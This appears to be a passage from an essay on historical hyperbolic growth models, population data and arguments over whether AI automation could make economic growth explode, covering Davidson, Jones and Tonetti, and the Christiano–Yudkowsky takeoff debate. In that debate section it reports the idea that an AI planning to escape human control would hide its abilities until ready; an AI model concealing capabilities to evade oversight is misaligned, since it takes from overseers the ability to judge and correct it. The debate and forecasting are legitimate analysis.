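Hunter-gatherer growth rates are a separate difficulty. A team led by Jabran Zahid used radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado to estimate that hunter-gatherers there increased by 0.041% a year, about the same rate as European farmers in the same period, according to Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015). At that rate a population doubles every 1,700 years, more than a hundred times faster than in Hanson's hunting mode. Such growth can't have lasted, since 50,000 years of it would multiply the population 800 million times. Hanson's slow average for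 hunters probably includes many booms and crashes, in which case the change to farming raised the growth rate less than his table suggests.

Hanson's curve never reaches infinity, because growth within each mode is steady, but it does allow another jump. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. If the next mode brings a similar change, Hanson calculates, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. There could be little warning, because a new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy. A sector that begins at a billionth of the total and doubles every two weeks would catch up with everything else in about 60 weeks, but would hardly affect the output figures for most of that time.

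These numbers rest on two or three earlier jumps, so they aren't worth much as forecasts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998, Hanson gave a doubling time of between one month and four years for the next mode. The May 2000 version gives sample dates of 1976 and 1996 for its arrival, both of which had already passed. He explains the jumps by suggesting that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Either way, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, as in the hyperbolic models, but it rises in steps.

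Evidence against a smooth curve does not imply that growth will stay steady. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but notes that if jumps like those Hanson describes kept coming, the one after next could follow within days, which is close to a singularity again. Garfinkel agrees that two past jumps would make a third more likely than not to someone who was fully convinced of the episodic model and had no other evidence.

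### When population left the curve

The break is easier to date than the trend, because population records since 1960 are good. Here is the formula that von Foerster and his colleagues published, next to the estimates in the 2024 revision by the United Nations. The formula's figures are for 1 January, the actual ones for 1 July, and the growth rates are yearly averages over the following decade:

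| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | – | – |

In the 1960s, the decade when Alexander says the singularity was cancelled, population grew faster than the formula predicted. By 1970 it was about 13% above the prediction. Growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and then declined, while the formula's growth rate kept rising. The two rates were about equal in the 1970s, but the population was already above the curve and stayed there until about 1993, the year when MacEachern told Gibbs the formula's accuracy started to falter. After that, the gap widened very quickly. The formula reached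 infinity in November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

The 1960s are a good date for the end of acceleration, but population did not fall clearly short of the hyperbolic curve until a generation later. Under the formula, population should have doubled in the 33 years after 1960, but it took about 38. Roodman's figures for output have the same pattern. Alexander's chart gives the earlier date because it shows doubling times, which stop falling as soon as acceleration stops.

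### Hyperbolic only since 1700

The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the whole record in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), and found a different kind of break. His equation for the growth rate has two parts:

growth rate = 1/T + population/C

The first part is constant, which gives exponential growth, and the second rises with population, which gives hyperbolic growth. Yakovenko estimates T at 2,800 years for the period from 10,000 BC to 1700, and the two parts are equal at a population of 390 million. Growth was nearly exponential while the population was a few million, and the second part mattered more as the population rose. The growth exponent B at any moment is population ÷ (population + 390 million), or about 0.01 in 10,000 BC, 0.3 in AD 1 and 0.6 in 1700. Most of those values lie inside Garfinkel's range, so a regression could easily miss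 this kind of acceleration.

Around 1700 the second part became about four times as strong. From then until 2000, population followed a nearly pure hyperbola with its singularity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. Yakovenko calculates that if the earlier curve had continued, there would be only about 0.8 billion people today and the singularity would come in 3130. He agrees with Alexander that growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, but he finds a kink at the Industrial Revolution that Alexander's chart lacks.

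Nielsen (2015) places the breaks elsewhere. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* finds three hyperbolic stretches, from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200 and from AD 1400 to 1950, with transitions between them. The last stretch shows no break at the Industrial Revolution. The disagreement is hard to settle while the early population estimates are so poor, and Yakovenko's break at 1700 also depends on them.

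Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000. But coal didn't matter much to the world economy until the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel told Christiano, so it can't explain a change around 1700. New crops and expanding trade fit that date better.

To avoid an infinite population, Yakovenko rounds off the end of the hyperbola:

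population = C ÷ √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the 32 has little effect and the curve nearly matches the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator above zero, so the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people instead of reaching a singularity. It then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

By contrast, the UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100, as IISD reported. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier peak of 9 billion in 2056, the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News) reported in 2026.

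Yakovenko's date is the least likely of the three. On his curve, population growth should have been fastest in 1998, at about 1.6% a year, but it had peaked three decades earlier at a higher rate. World population has also already passed his maximum, although the World Bank figures he used run slightly below the UN's. The world is still adding about 70 million people a year, so a peak in 2030 would require a sudden collapse in births or a great many deaths.

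## Whether AI would make growth accelerate again

Alexander's claim about AI does not require machines to be much smarter than people, as long as more money buys more research.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, makes the same argument in economists' terms. In his example, Google announces robots that can do any job more cheaply than a human. Extra output could then produce extra workers, which it has not done in rich countries since about 1880, when birth rates were falling while incomes rose. Davidson dates the break eighty years earlier than Alexander does because he looks at the countries with the most advanced technology, while Alexander looks at the whole world.

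### The condition for a new feedback loop

Kremer's condition for hyperbolic growth was λ > βf, with λ for the gain from extra researchers, β for ideas getting harder to find and f for the share of inputs that money can't expand. Population in his model followed the food supply, but someone has to pay for AI workers. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on them, and none of them wear out, then:

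workforce growth = constant × technology ÷ workers^f

This rate rises as long as technology grows more than f times as fast as the workforce. In the research equation, the growth rate of technology rises as long as it is less than λ/β times the growth rate of the workforce. The two rates can keep rising together only if λ/β is larger than f, which is Kremer's condition again.

At present, people are among the inputs that money can't expand, which alone raised f from 0.1 to 0.4 in Roodman's worked example. Machines that could replace people in every job would bring f back down to 0.1, because natural resources would be the only such input left. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the American estimate, the loop works only if f is below 0.32. It would therefore fail at the current 0.4, but full automation would bring f well below that limit.

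Even then, the acceleration could be slow. If f is 0.1 and both growth rates are already rising in step, growth in this model takes about 230 years to go from 3% to infinity, or about 70 years from 10%. This would take less time if computing power kept getting cheaper, since each dollar would then buy more AI workers than the year before.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that users can run with their own assumptions, includes this effect. Investment pays for chips and for research that makes both chips and algorithms more efficient. The extra computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output, and part of the increase pays for the next round of investment. The model also slows growth by making rapid building more expensive, limiting energy, and accounting for the heat that large-scale computing adds to the environment. Users can also add an input that never grows. But the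 model assumes that a benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions and that there is no technological progress outside AI, so it is more useful for seeing what a set of assumptions implies than for predicting a date.

### Tasks that only people can do

The condition treats f as a constant, which is reasonable only if more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume that it can't. Every task in their model is a "weak link": with infinite amounts of every task but one, output is still finite. (This is the same Jones whose research equation Kremer adopted.)

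How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. Suppose it is 0.5 between tasks too, and machines do the tasks that make up 90% of costs. Then:

output = 1 ÷ (0.9/machine work + 0.1/human work)

Every quantity starts at 1. If human work stays there while machine work grows, the result is:

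| Machine work | Output | Share of output paid for human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| infinite | 10 | 100% |

As machine work becomes plentiful, its price falls sharply and most spending goes to whatever is still scarce. Human work counts towards f, so f passes 0.32 once machine work has grown just over fourfold. After that, growth stops accelerating unless machines take over more of the remaining tasks. A tenfold rise in output would be an enormous but one-time gain.

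The effect is much smaller when AI takes over a small part of the economy. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so Jones estimates that infinite software would make the country only 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti find support for their model in the past seventy years. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so most growth came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity gains. The weak point is the data on which tasks firms automated and when. The economists got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they themselves call this measurement "heroic".

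Their forecasts depend heavily on which part of the past AI resembles. If AI continues the broad pattern since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only because machines eventually take over the last human tasks. Growth accelerates in both cases, so the best-known argument for bottlenecks is consistent with Alexander's view that AI could make growth accelerate again, but it implies a slower acceleration.

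How fast growth would accelerate is far from settled. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, published a few weeks before the current draft of the same paper, Coey (2026) quoted its forecasts that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will come sooner. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), output also goes to infinity in finite time once automation of both production and research has gone far enough.

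Much depends on whether firms can reorganise work to remove the human step. Davidson thinks they might, but he also mentions jobs such as caring for people, where customers may specifically want a human. That preference could keep one task scarce however good the machines become.

### Davidson's odds

Davidson's report defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. In 2021 he estimated a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and a probability of more than a third that such AI would cause it if it arrived. Multiplying the two gives the report's headline figure of more than 10%. AI progress since 2021 is relevant mainly to the first probability. The second is a judgement about economics, and most of the objections he considered are about that judgement.

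Economists who forecast growth to 2100 didn't expect it to be explosive. In the largest survey Davidson found, they predicted on average that income per person would grow by 2.1% a year, and all were at least 90% sure that growth would average less than 5%. Davidson gives these forecasts limited weight because the survey showed the economists growth rates for the twentieth century and didn't mention the longer record or advanced AI.

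A rate of 30% is also about three times China's average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, when it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% in about 1900 would have looked just as impossible beforehand. That is a good reason not to rule out 30%, although the earlier increases took centuries.

Davidson takes the lack of early signs more seriously. The economist William Nordhaus looked in American data for evidence that an explosion was approaching and didn't find it. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt that one would happen within about twenty years, but thinks it is only weak evidence about the rest of the century.

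Physical and political limits could also slow growth. Mines and power stations take time to build, experiments can't always be sped up, and governments may restrict what AI is allowed to do. Davidson answers that the rewards for removing these obstacles would be huge, and that it could be enough for a single country to remove them. He also notes that some bacteria can double in ten minutes, so a complex system can physically grow that fast. The comparison doesn't help much, because bacteria keep up that rate only until they run short of food. Davidson was unsure, and put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half.

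The most important objection to Alexander's post is that ideas may have become much harder to find. If that ended the acceleration, buying more researchers might not restore it. Davidson tested this with several growth models. In those models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if extra output had still led to extra people, even with research getting harder at the rate economists have observed, and the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if research had been easier. This supports Alexander's diagnosis only to the extent that the models describe research correctly.

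Predictions of an intelligence explosion assume sustained accelerating growth, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has justified that assumption. One of his reasons is that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance. In the research equation, that would mean a small λ or a large β, either of which makes λ > βf harder to satisfy.

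Davidson expects growth to slow without advanced AI. He puts about 75% probability on the theory that steady income growth since 1900 depended on a steadily growing population, and population growth is now slowing. If that theory is right, it isn't safe to assume that growth will continue at today's rate until 2100 either.

### If the historical curve is wrong

Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, makes the case without AI in *The Duplicator*. He imagines a machine, from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies people. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods and have ideas that raise productivity by 5% in the first year, and every ten units buy one copy. The numbers eventually grow too large for his spreadsheet to display. When he makes the population grow exponentially instead, the spreadsheet handles about a thousand simulated years.

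The example passes Kremer's test easily because it has no fixed input and its ideas never get harder to find, so β and f are both zero. Karnofsky addresses the second assumption in a footnote, where he says that more people speed up progress only if their number grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

None of this arithmetic uses ancient population figures. In a companion post, *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that his conclusions would stand even if better data showed that growth had come in separate stages, as Hanson proposed. He says the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker, because he cites the historical fit as support for the theory.

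*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) supports the theory in a different way. The models economists use to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once investment can increase the supply of labour, and they also fit the Malthusian past reasonably well. The argument about AI can therefore start from modern economies, although it still needs a value for β that applies to future research.

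Christiano draws a weaker conclusion from history than the chart in Alexander's post suggests. When he and Garfinkel argued over the ancient data, Christiano said that historical extrapolation left him at "maybe, maybe not" on whether a takeoff was near, and that losing the argument wouldn't obviously change this. He thought even that uncertainty was a big change from assuming that the future will resemble the last few decades. To form a more definite view, he looked at what was happening in technology.

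### Gradual acceleration or a sudden break

Christiano also used accelerating growth to predict how AI would arrive, calling it "another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so growth of about 19% a year would come before growth of 100%. A hyperbola with B = 1 behaves this way, with doublings that take four years, then two, then one.

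Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably destroy the world, rejected this in a 2021 online debate with Christiano. He expects world GDP to stay on its trend of about 5% growth a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In his view, slightly weaker systems will exist beforehand but may hardly affect output. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, and an AI that planned to escape human control would have reason to hide its abilities until it was ready.

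Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it, so the effects should build up gradually. Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last but grows without limit if it is 1.001 times the size.

The growth equation also has a threshold, where λ equals βf, but just beyond it B is barely above zero and growth speeds up very slowly. A small excess of neutrons matters so much in a chain reaction because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas an economy takes years to double. A sudden break in output would require either a steep drop in f or a feedback loop that runs much faster than the economy.

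Alexander reviewed the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought Yudkowsky's view required a strange pattern of progress, in which AI first helps researchers a little, then brings no further benefit for a long time, and then suddenly becomes superintelligent. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

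A gradual takeoff could still be very quick. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes a later model by Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Economic output may also be a poor warning sign, as Yudkowsky suggests. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner. Faster growth requires machines to take over nearly every link in the chain, while a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

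### A loop inside AI research

Alexander's loop runs through the whole economy, but a smaller one could also exist within AI companies. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a paper for the research organisation Forethought, call the possible result a "software intelligence explosion".

If the number of chips stays fixed and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the quality of the software, the research equation becomes:

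software growth = δ × software^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. This is Kremer's condition with f equal to 1, so for the same λ and β it is harder to meet than the condition for the whole economy. But β would have to be estimated from software research, and it may be very different from the 3.1 estimated for American technology in general. The equation also assumes that more researchers can make progress with the same chips. If they need to run large experiments, they will have to compete for computing power, and λ will be smaller.

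The software loop might improve AI very quickly while factories, power stations and GDP changed little. If it failed, the wider loop might still work, though more slowly, because rising output would pay for more chips. In a footnote to his note on economic history, Karnofsky suggests that fully automating research would be enough for explosive growth even if producing goods still required some human work. The weak-links argument implies the opposite, since that human work would eventually hold output back.

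Economists would need estimates of λ, β and f for an economy in which AI does the research to choose between these views, and they don't have them yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for future research to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, taking into account feedback from the wider economy.
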